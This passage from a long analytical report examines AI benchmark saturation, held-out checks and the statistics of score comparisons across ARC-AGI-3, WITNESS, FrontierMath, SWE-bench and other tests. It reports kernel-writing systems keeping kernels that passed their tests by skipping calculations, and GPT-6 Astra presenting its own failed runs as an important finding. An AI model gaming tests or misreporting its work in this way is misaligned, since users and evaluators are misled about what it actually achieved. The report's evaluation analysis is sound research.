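The comparison is also very weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturated at the overall rate of 48%, there would be a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated. Even the strongest possible result in favour of secrecy, with none saturated, would therefore have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The study doesn't rule out a large protective effect from secrecy.

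Benchmarks also saturate when models master the task. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation isn't bad in itself, and secrecy shouldn't prevent it when the progress is real. A private benchmark could work as intended and still saturate as fast as a public one. To distinguish mastery from targeting, researchers would need to know whether the leading models' gains carried over to new tasks, which the index doesn't measure.

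The index also depends heavily on how it treats the number of test items. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its number of items. If the best model scores 90% on a 1,000-item test and the fifth best scores 85%, the index is about 0.70, on the border of high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, it would be almost zero. When the researchers used the ordinary standard error for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated.

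Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and gave ARC-AGI as an unsaturated example. GPT-5.6 Sol has since scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

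## What happened when a model saturated ARC-AGI-3?

The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to almost 100% in less than six months. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.26%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 0.25% and xAI's Grok 4.20 zero, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Alberto notes that Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%. The table gives the main results since then on the semi-private games, from ARC Prize's *Results* and its pages on individual models.

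| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official harness of July |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not named |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not named |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

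ARC Prize's list doesn't include the harness used for each score. Its entry for GPT-6 matches Astra's Provider Adapter result, so the scores for Argon and Fable 5.2 may also come from adapters. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% came from an adapter.

Scores tend to be either very high or very low. Of the 15 entries with ARC-AGI-3 scores since the start of September, six are above 96%, seven are at about 10% or less, and two fall in between. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected even models able to solve the games to need many more actions than people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human finisher on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. If understanding the games is the main difficulty, a moderate improvement in working out their rules could produce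 a very large jump in the score.

### What each harness keeps

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward its own notes but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and summarises older material when the conversation grows too long.

Suppose a model works out over ten moves that a switch opens a door only while the character is carrying a key. In the Standard harness, the model has to write this down. If it notes only that the switch sometimes works, it will have to rediscover the key's role.

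ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much reasoning the model generates before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort affected scores a lot in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the other. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately reasons in its visible notes instead, and the harness keeps those notes. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance may also have contributed.

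On games that Astra solved at the same effort level in both harnesses, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), presumably because the model had to redo less of its reasoning.

### Comparing like with like

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. According to a footnote, OpenAI changed two settings for Astra's run, but the table gives no Sol score with the same settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the scores come from two different tests, and acknowledges that The Next Web's own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

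Sol's 7.8% should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, because both come from the Standard harness. The gain is then 55 points instead of 92. The nearest Sol figure to compare with Astra's adapter score is the 38.3% that OpenAI measured on the public games, up from 13.3% in the official harness. If the same settings had also nearly tripled Sol's score on the semi-private games, it would have reached about 22%, and Astra's gain with the adapter would be about 77 points.

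The headline in The Next Web is exaggerated. The adapter accounts for much of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, but Sol was still far from saturating the public games with similar settings. Astra also improved greatly in the harness that gave it the least help.

The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI argued that the official harness had handicapped Sol, because the company trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. The Decoder also asks whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, the two companies' models weren't tested on equal terms, and Sol's score of 7.8% may understate its ability relative to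 Opus 5, which scored 30.2%.

ARC Prize still believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. The adapter score is more useful to customers who want to know how well Astra works in OpenAI's products, while the Standard score is more useful for comparing companies.

The scores for Opus 5 and Astra can't be compared exactly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window allowed only one ARC-AGI-3 run, at high effort. The closest figure for Astra is 54.8%, at high effort in the Standard harness, a lead of about 25 points instead of 70. The two companies' "high" settings may allow different amounts of thinking, and ARC Prize tested Opus 5 before it started labelling scores by harness.

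ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5 or 5.1. The 97.7% score belongs to the later Fable 5.2.

### The same models on WITNESS

On the private WITNESS path puzzles, the leading models were much closer together. Ning and colleagues ran 18 models in the same harness, each at its highest available reasoning setting. On each turn, a model receives the board as text, its recent attempts at the level and any rules it has recorded. It can queue up to 16 actions but can't run code. If it fails to solve a level within 300 actions, the run ends, so one hard level early in a game can keep it from attempting any later ones.

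According to Ning and colleagues, this harness carries forward what a model records but not its private reasoning. The fairer ARC-AGI-3 figure to compare with Astra's WITNESS results is therefore 62.7%.

Each model played 17 games five times, which makes 85 runs. Each run had 20 levels, for 1,700 in total. RHAE-L5 covers the first five levels of each game, which mostly introduce the rules, and RHAE-L20 covers all 20.

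| Measure | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHAE-L5 | 36.4 | 30.6 | 27.6 |
| RHAE-L5 without caps | 156.3 | 210.9 | 182.7 |
| Levels solved, of 1,700 | 414 | 405 | 389 |
| Complete runs, of 85 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| RHAE-L20 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 11.3 |

Fable 5 ranks first and Astra last on RHAE-L5, but the order reverses on RHAE-L20. Opus 5 leads if the scoring doesn't cap the credit for playing more efficiently than people. Some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

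The reversal occurs because the score weights each level by its number. Over 20 levels, the weights add up to 210, and the first five levels contribute only 15, or 7%. Level 20 alone contributes almost 10%. A model that completes one game therefore scores far higher than one that completes only the early levels of several.

Astra either completed a game or got stuck early more often than Fable 5 and Opus 5 did, similar to what ARC Prize observed of leading models on its own games. Astra's ten complete runs account for 200 of the 389 levels it solved, and its other 75 runs averaged 2.5 levels each. In their incomplete runs, Fable 5 averaged 4.5 levels and Opus 5 averaged 4.4. But each model played every game five times, so Astra's ten complete runs could come from as few as two games.

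GPT-6 Astra Pro, which OpenAI offers on its more expensive plans, did slightly better, scoring 29.8 on RHAE-L5 and 12.8 on RHAE-L20. It also completed ten runs.

Comparing models from the same company gives a better idea of how much of the gain carried over. The ARC-AGI-3 figures below either predate the adapter or come from the Standard harness.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | RHAE-L5 | Levels solved | RHAE-L20 |
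|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 7.8 to 62.7 | 23.0 to 27.6 | 262 to 389 | 3.4 to 11.3 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 1.5 to 30.2 | 22.8 to 30.6 | 203 to 405 | 1.8 to 9.4 |

Astra did better than Sol on the held-out suite, solving about 50% more levels and completing ten runs, while Sol completed none. But Astra's score on the introductory levels rose by less than 5 points, compared with 55 points on ARC-AGI-3.

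Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Opus 5 scored about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3 but only a third higher on RHAE-L5. Whatever makes ARC-AGI-3 scores rise faster than WITNESS scores doesn't seem to be limited to OpenAI. Both companies may have trained on similar games, or ARC-AGI-3 may be unusually sensitive to the kind of progress both were making.

### Prime Agent on DiG-bench

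DiG-bench, the suite of text games with hidden rules and goals, can't show whether Astra's gain carried over, because Battleday and colleagues finished their runs on 11 August, three weeks before Astra was released. They did test Prime Agent, an agent product that can run code and had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Opus 5 as its model.

Eight models were tested on all 70 games in the basic harness, which has no code tools. Opus 5 was the strongest, with 50 wins, and Qwen 3.6 27B was the weakest, with one. Prime Agent, tested on the 20 games in the two hardest tiers, did no better there than Opus 5 in the basic harness. More elaborate harnesses also didn't help Kimi K3 or Gemini 3.1 Pro on those games.

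This is a good example of a benchmark gain that didn't carry over, but the gain came from the harness, since both conditions used Opus 5. Most models played each of the 20 games only once, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers also chose these tiers because they were hard for models.

On WITNESS, by contrast, Prime Agent more than doubled Opus 5's score. Code helps with reading a large grid and searching possible paths, and DiG-bench requires much less of both. Prime Agent's tools therefore seem to transfer between grid games but not to games played on a line of text.

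### Why Astra's lead shrank

Code tools can't explain why Astra leads on ARC-AGI-3 but has no clear lead on WITNESS. ARC Prize doesn't enable code execution in its official tests unless it says so, and the WITNESS harness doesn't allow it. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model wrote its own maze solver and a program to predict the movements of patrolling enemies, but the 62.7% and 99.9% figures don't include those runs.

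#### Help from the harness

A better explanation is that WITNESS gives every model support that models must provide for themselves in the Standard harness. Ning and colleagues also ran Opus 5 in a minimal harness resembling ARC Prize's, and its score on the private games fell from 30.6 to 11.3. Replacing the text board with the raw grid had lowered its score by only 0.3 points, so most of the drop seems to come from losing the structured memory and other support.

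Astra may need less help from the harness because, as ARC Prize found, its notes are unusually precise and dense. In one game, it invented a shorthand for the lengths of several coloured mechanisms and the order in which to change them. Such good notes are a large advantage when they are a model's only memory, but the advantage should shrink when the harness prompts all models to keep a list of rules and shows each one its recent attempts.

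This would account for both sets of results without assuming any special training on puzzle games. It is still conjecture, because the published harness comparison doesn't include Astra. Running Astra in the minimal WITNESS harness would test it directly. If good notes explain Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3, its performance should drop much less than Opus 5's did.

#### Reading the grid

On ARC-AGI-3, a model has to find objects among 4,096 cells, while on WITNESS it gets a labelled board. If Astra's main improvement were in reading grids, that improvement would help it less on WITNESS. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the text versions of ARC-AGI-3 games suggests the format can matter a great deal.

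Perception probably doesn't explain Astra's lead over Opus 5. Opus 5 did just as well on WITNESS with the raw grid as with the text board, so trouble reading the grid didn't hold it back. But ARC-AGI-3 scenes contain more kinds of moving objects than a path puzzle, so Opus 5 might still find them harder to read. Perception could matter more in the comparison with Opus 4.8, whose WITNESS score halved without the text board.

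#### Harder or different rules

Both models struggled to find the WITNESS rules but had little trouble applying them. On the validation games, Opus 5 scored 59.9 and Astra 63.7 without the written rules, and both scored about 98 with them. Even here the ranking depended on the measure, because without the rules Opus 5 cleared all five levels in 30 of its 40 runs and Astra in 25.

A suite with harder rules could hold back two models of different ability in the same way. But WITNESS also differs from ARC-AGI-3 in how the player learns the rules. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player mostly experiments by pressing a key and watching what changes. In WITNESS, the player usually submits a whole path, and the game then highlights the cells that broke a rule. A model could be much better at the first kind of experiment without being better at the second. That narrow skill could come from general training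 as easily as from practice on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3.

#### Targeted training

Training aimed at ARC-AGI-3 would also produce a large gain there and a small one on WITNESS. Battleday and colleagues suggest that leading models can discover the rules of so many new games because developers now train them in a vast range of reinforcement learning environments, and many short games resemble something a model has practised. They present this as speculation about frontier models generally and have no information about Astra's training.

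OpenAI's public statements don't settle whether Astra's training targeted ARC-AGI-3. The launch announcement attributes Astra to work on initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions targeted training for professional tasks. Its main text does not discuss training on hidden-rule games. A footnote says that the two changed settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this applies to the harness, not the training data.

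OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen old software vulnerabilities, so it built a cybersecurity test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The announcement describes no comparable check for ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize's own safeguard is indirect. It tests commercial models only if the company behind them earns more than $10 million a month from its models, on the theory that customers push such companies to make generally useful models. Customers do exert that pressure, but it wouldn't stop a large company from adding some puzzle games to a very broad training programme.

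A specialised system can score highly on this benchmark. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline. This is higher than Astra's Standard score, although the competition uses different hidden games and lets entrants design their whole system for the benchmark. The result shows that a high score doesn't require the general abilities of a leading commercial model, but it isn't evidence of how OpenAI trained its model.

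Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 probably came partly from general progress, not only from targeting, because Astra also did much better than Sol on some other tests. It scored 41.4% to Sol's 18.1% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, and 64.6% to Sol's 22.4% on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work on a computer. But it barely improved on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, scoring 61.2 to Sol's 60.9, and was behind Opus 5, at 63.1. These uneven results can't show how much general progress contributed to the ARC-AGI-3 gain.

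Of these explanations, help from the harness has the most direct experimental support, at least for Opus 5. The difference between the two kinds of rule is also a plausible explanation. The scores could be explained without targeted training, but they don't rule it out.

### Progress towards generalisation?

ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization". Gregory Kamradt, its president, says in OpenAI's announcement that the model is a "meaningful step change" in solving new environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. ARC Prize bases its view partly on replays in which the model wrote down the rules of a game and then used them to plan. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize had seen an early form of this in Opus 5, which translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

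The replays are better evidence than the score alone because they show a model writing an account of how a game works when it had not seen that game before. Earlier models had mistaken the games for Tetris or Breakout. But replays can't show how many similar games a model practised on, and a model that had practised on thousands might write equally good notes.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It had said at the benchmark's launch that saturation would not prove that.

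The matched scores resolve most of The Next Web's objection to the comparison with Sol, because they still show a gain of 55 points. Gary Marcus's question about how robust the ability is remains open. On WITNESS, Astra finished more games than any rival except its Pro version, which finished as many, but it learned the introductory levels no better than Opus 5 or Fable 5. The ability carried over partly to new games, and how much appears to have carried over depends on whether one looks at the introductory levels or at finished games.

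## What have held-out checks found in mathematics and software?

Evaluators have run held-out checks in mathematics and software for longer than in hidden-rule games. Leading models have scored 0 to 73 points lower on new tasks than on established tests. The largest drops are hard to interpret because nobody has shown that the new tasks are as easy as the old ones.

### Grade-school mathematics

The best-controlled result comes from GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that Zhang and colleagues commissioned to match GSM8K. When they tested models on both sets in 2024, the largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was about 8 points. Nearly every version of Phi and Mistral, two families of mostly small models, scored higher on GSM8K, and Gemma, Yi and a few other families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, hardly dropped, and some Claude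 models scored slightly higher on GSM1k.

The leading companies may have been more careful to keep test problems out of their training data, or their models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. If they are right, a model can pass a held-out check even if its training data contained the benchmark.

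The models whose scores dropped had still learned some mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model over 25 times its size.

To find out whether memorisation caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a model trained with synthetic feedback on each step of a solution, had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models' scores barely dropped, even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems. The researchers suggest that developers may also have overfitted by collecting training data similar to the benchmark, or by choosing the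 saved version of a model that scored best on it.

GSM1k's main weakness is that it could reveal little about the strongest models. By June 2024, the best reported scores on GSM8K were above 95%. If a model can solve 95% of the problems without having memorised the answers, memorisation can add at most 5 points. The new problems were also slightly easier, which could hide a small drop in scores.

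### FrontierMath near its ceiling

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult original problems from the research group Epoch AI, allows a similar check. OpenAI has had access to many of the problems, while Epoch AI has withheld others. If access helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the problems OpenAI could see than on the withheld ones.

On Tier 4, the hardest level, OpenAI reports scores of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It gives one score per model and doesn't separate the problems it could see from the withheld ones. But a score as high as Astra's leaves little room for a gap. If a model scores *s* overall and a fraction *f* of the problems was withheld, its score on the withheld problems, *h*, must satisfy

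$$h \ge 1 - \frac{1-s}{f}$$

If 40% of the problems were withheld, Astra must have solved at least 94% of them, even if all its errors were on those problems. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 57.5% for Sol, so Sol could have done much worse on the withheld problems than on the rest. Both figures assume that the reported scores cover all the problems, including the withheld ones.

OpenAI's access also can't explain why an Anthropic model scored almost 88%. Much of the recent progress on FrontierMath must have another cause, which could be better mathematical reasoning or practice on problems of a similar style.

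The test is less useful for comparing models now that top scores are close to the maximum. The scores of Astra, Fable 5.1 and Anthropic's Opus 5 (73.2%) match 40, 36 and 30 correct answers out of 41. If the test has 41 problems, Astra's 10-point lead over Fable 5.1 is a difference of four problems and could easily be chance. Two models that solve almost every FrontierMath problem could also differ greatly on harder mathematics.

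Open problems don't have this ceiling, and no training data can contain their solutions. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that figure to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186. This is strong evidence that the model's mathematical ability extends beyond benchmark problems. It is less useful for measuring how much that ability improved, because a list of successes omits the problems the model failed to solve.

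### Unpublished research mathematics

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often score close to the leading commercial models on well-known mathematics tests. In *SOOHAK*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two groups on new problems that mathematicians had written and kept unpublished. The 702 problems in SOOHAK-Mini range from school olympiad to early graduate level. The 340 in the Challenge set are at graduate or near-research level, and a single problem often took its author a day or more to write.

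The table gives average accuracy over three attempts, in percent.

| Model | Open-weight | SOOHAK-Mini | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 72.2 | 26.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 71.7 | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 51.4 | 10.4 |
| Kimi 2.5 | Yes | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| GLM-5 | Yes | 63.1 | 9.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 61.0 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 56.2 | 8.0 |

Kimi 2.5, the best open-weight model, came within about 6 points of GPT-5 on SOOHAK-Mini but scored about half as much as GPT-5 on the Challenge set. The gap in ability seems to widen even after allowing for the lower scores on the Challenge set. GPT-5's odds of solving a problem were 1.3 times Kimi's on SOOHAK-Mini and 2.2 times on the Challenge set. Son and colleagues conclude that open-weight models transfer less reliably to unpublished, research-like mathematics.

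Their method of choosing problems weakens this conclusion. They accepted most Challenge problems only if several large open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, had failed to solve them. This selection lowers those models' scores. For example, suppose two equally good models can each solve half of 400 candidate problems, and which problems one solves is unrelated to which the other solves. If the organisers keep only the 200 that model A fails, model A will score zero on the test and model B about 50%. Real models vary from one attempt to the next, so the effect is less extreme.

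The filter may not explain the whole gap. Son and colleagues don't name Kimi 2.5 or GLM-5 among the models used for filtering, yet both scored far below GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The filter could still have lowered their scores if open-weight models tend to fail on the same problems. Not every commercial model outscored the open-weight ones, since Opus 4.5 scored below Kimi 2.5 on both sets.

Secrecy alone also can't explain the wider gap, because the SOOHAK-Mini problems were just as new and unpublished. The Challenge set differs from SOOHAK-Mini in difficulty and subject, and perhaps in how much reasoning its problems require. With a larger token budget and a higher reasoning setting, GPT-OSS-120B solved 29.7% of the Challenge problems in at least one of three attempts, up from 18.5%. That halved the gap with GPT-5's 40.9%, although GPT-5 might also have improved with more reasoning.

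The ranking changed again on 99 faulty questions, where the correct response was to point out the flaw. GLM-5 scored highest, at 49.5%, ahead of every commercial model. SOOHAK provides some evidence that open-weight models were further behind on very difficult mathematics than on familiar tests, but it can't show that benchmark-targeted training was the reason.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

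SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from 12 public Python projects. A model receives the description of a real bug or request and the code from before the fix, then writes a change that must pass hidden tests. OpenAI introduced the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the claim in its title. One is that many of the benchmark's tests were faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

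That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, only slightly above the best score at the time, 80.9%. By early 2026, a higher score could therefore mean a model was better at guessing what the tests required. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django, a popular web framework. If prior knowledge explains all 31 successes, these problems alone added about 6 points to GPT-5.2's score.

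OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had the correct answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the most serious cases for such leaks.

This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. It is much weaker evidence of how many points they gained from it, because OpenAI didn't run them on a matched set of new problems. A model's knowledge of Django's later releases is also useful to people who work with Django, though it won't help on a company's private code.

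### Newer software tasks

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, which has both public problems and problems from private code, and reports results from the public part. When OpenAI questioned models about the public problems, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model could recite a complete fix. Scores on private code would be a stronger check on leaks, but a lower score there wouldn't prove that a model had memorised the public problems, because private projects may also be larger or less conventional.

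Test sets such as SWE-rebench keep adding recent problems. Batches can differ in difficulty, but evaluators can still compare two models fairly by running both on the same batch, provided it is newer than either model's training data.

The cybersecurity test that OpenAI built from recent vulnerabilities takes the same approach. It is a version of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack, and it covers vulnerabilities from June to August 2026.

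| | ExploitBench | June to August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| Astra's lead | 21.5 points | 33.5 points |

Sol and Astra both scored far lower on the new vulnerabilities, but Astra's lead grew. If Astra had gained mainly by memorising old vulnerabilities, its lead should have shrunk. The check therefore suggests that Astra's improvement over Sol is real, but that its perfect score overstates what it can do with new vulnerabilities.

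The original test may have understated the improvement because Astra had already reached the maximum score. The new vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit for reasons unrelated to memory, so the 61-point fall in Astra's score isn't a reliable measure of contamination. OpenAI built and ran the new version itself, and published scores for only these two models.

In ordinary programming, the size of Astra's improvement depends heavily on the test. Astra scored 20.6 points higher than Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but only 1.4 points higher on DeepSWE. It also gained 21.2 points on OpenAI's internal database-migration tasks. Those tasks are private, but OpenAI could have used the results to guide Astra's training, so they aren't an independent check.

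### Fast code that fails on other inputs

Overfitting can also happen when an AI system searches for a better program, even if nobody trains the model on the test. GPU kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics processors, are a common target because a computer can measure their speed automatically. The system writes many versions, checks each on some test inputs and keeps the fastest that passes.

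A kernel can pass its tests by leaving out work that the test inputs don't require. Suppose a kernel processes numbers in blocks of 32, and every test input has a length divisible by 32. A version that ignores leftover numbers will be slightly faster and pass every test, but it will give wrong answers on an input of length 100.

Víctor Gallego found in 2026 that 16 of 53 apparent improvements to GPU kernels (30%) failed on held-out configurations. This is the clearest case here of a held-out check removing a false gain. With only 53 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 45%. The rate also depends on how thorough the original tests were, so it doesn't carry over to other kernel benchmarks.

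Researchers can sometimes find such failures by reading the code. *KernelClaw* (2026) presents a system of several AI agents that write kernels, and describes an inspection of its fastest results. Most were valid, but two were fast because of shortcuts or missing calculations that the tests had not exposed. After the researchers replaced these two with slower, valid versions, the system's average speed-ups were still 14.5%, 31.5% and 22.8% higher than the best competing results on three sets of tasks. Inspection can reveal shortcuts that tests on new inputs would miss, but it takes expert time, and the researchers inspected only selected kernels.

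### Professional work

GDPval tests models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-written data, has extended it with held-out tasks and lists five models' scores on both sets of tasks.

| Model | Original GDPval | Held-out extension | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
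| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 had the lowest score on the original tasks and the highest on the new ones. Every model dropped by at least 13 points, so the new tasks are probably harder. Greater difficulty alone wouldn't explain why the other four models dropped by 9 to 14 points more than Fable 5. Targeting the original benchmark could produce this pattern, but Anthropic made Fable 5 as well as Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, so a company-wide policy of targeting is a poor explanation. Fable 5 might instead have struggled with something specific to the original tasks, such as the required format. Mercor gives no margins of error on its leaderboard and doesn't explain there how it matched the two sets of tasks, so even the change in ranking is weak evidence.

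Epoch AI tested models on work from its own office, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round gave six models 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of requirements met, using the same requirements Epoch sets for its employees. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%, although Astra was slightly ahead at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

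A month later, the position had reversed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these newer models from the same two companies roughly tied at the top of the index, but Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% on Epoch's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

The 17-point difference is probably too large to be chance alone, but its size is uncertain. If the difference between the two models typically varied by 25 points from one task to another, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. This lowers that model's average, just as SOOHAK's filter lowers the scores of the models used in it.

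Even if the difference is real, it can't show that OpenAI's model was more closely fitted to benchmarks, because Epoch's tasks require skills that automatically graded tests rarely measure. In one task from the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A company could neglect this kind of judgement even if it trained its model without any regard to benchmarks.

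Hong and colleagues also warn against treating 65% as nearly finished work, because if an employee had submitted any of these outputs, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. None of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard on any task.

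## What does a statistical tie on a held-out suite mean?

On the private WITNESS games, Fable 5 solved 414 of 1,700 levels and GPT-6 Astra solved 389. Two scores are statistically tied when the difference between them is too small to distinguish from zero, given the measurement uncertainty. A tie may mean that two models are about equally good, or only that the test was too imprecise to show which is better.

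### Standard errors and confidence intervals

A test contains only some of the questions its builders could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats those questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on such a sample and its score on the whole set. If a model answers a proportion *s* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error is

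$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

A score's 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of it. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true score. Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 DiG-bench games, or 71%. That score has a standard error of 5.4 points, so the interval runs from about 61% to 82%.

The difference between two independent scores has a larger standard error than either score alone:

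$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

Fable 5 leads by 25 levels on WITNESS, or 1.5 percentage points. Even if every level were an independent question, the standard error would also be 1.5 points and the confidence interval would run from −1.4 to 4.3, which includes zero, so the models are statistically tied. The levels are far from independent, and the true uncertainty is several times larger.

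### Why the usual formula fails on small suites

The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation can be poor when there are few results. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 results on small tests with known true scores. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

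The formula is least accurate near 0% and 100%. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain. On DiG-bench, Qwen 3.6 27B won one of 70 games. The formula gives an interval of −1.4% to 4.2%, but a win rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, a better method for yes-or-no results, is 0.3% to 7.7%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model on independent questions. When questions came in related groups, only their Bayesian method gave accurate intervals. The comparison favoured this method because it assumed the same statistical model that had generated the data. In further simulations where its assumptions didn't match the data, it still generally did at least as well as the usual formula.

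### Seventeen games or 1,700 levels

The 1,700 levels come from only 17 games, and the results from any one game are closely related. A run that gets stuck on level three scores zero on the next 17 levels, and a model that can't work out a game's rule may fail in all five runs.

Statisticians call such groups of related results clusters. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, accounting for clusters raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The effect is similar when many problems come from one template. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of grade-school problems. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

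If each cluster contains *m* results, a simple correction is to multiply the ordinary standard error by

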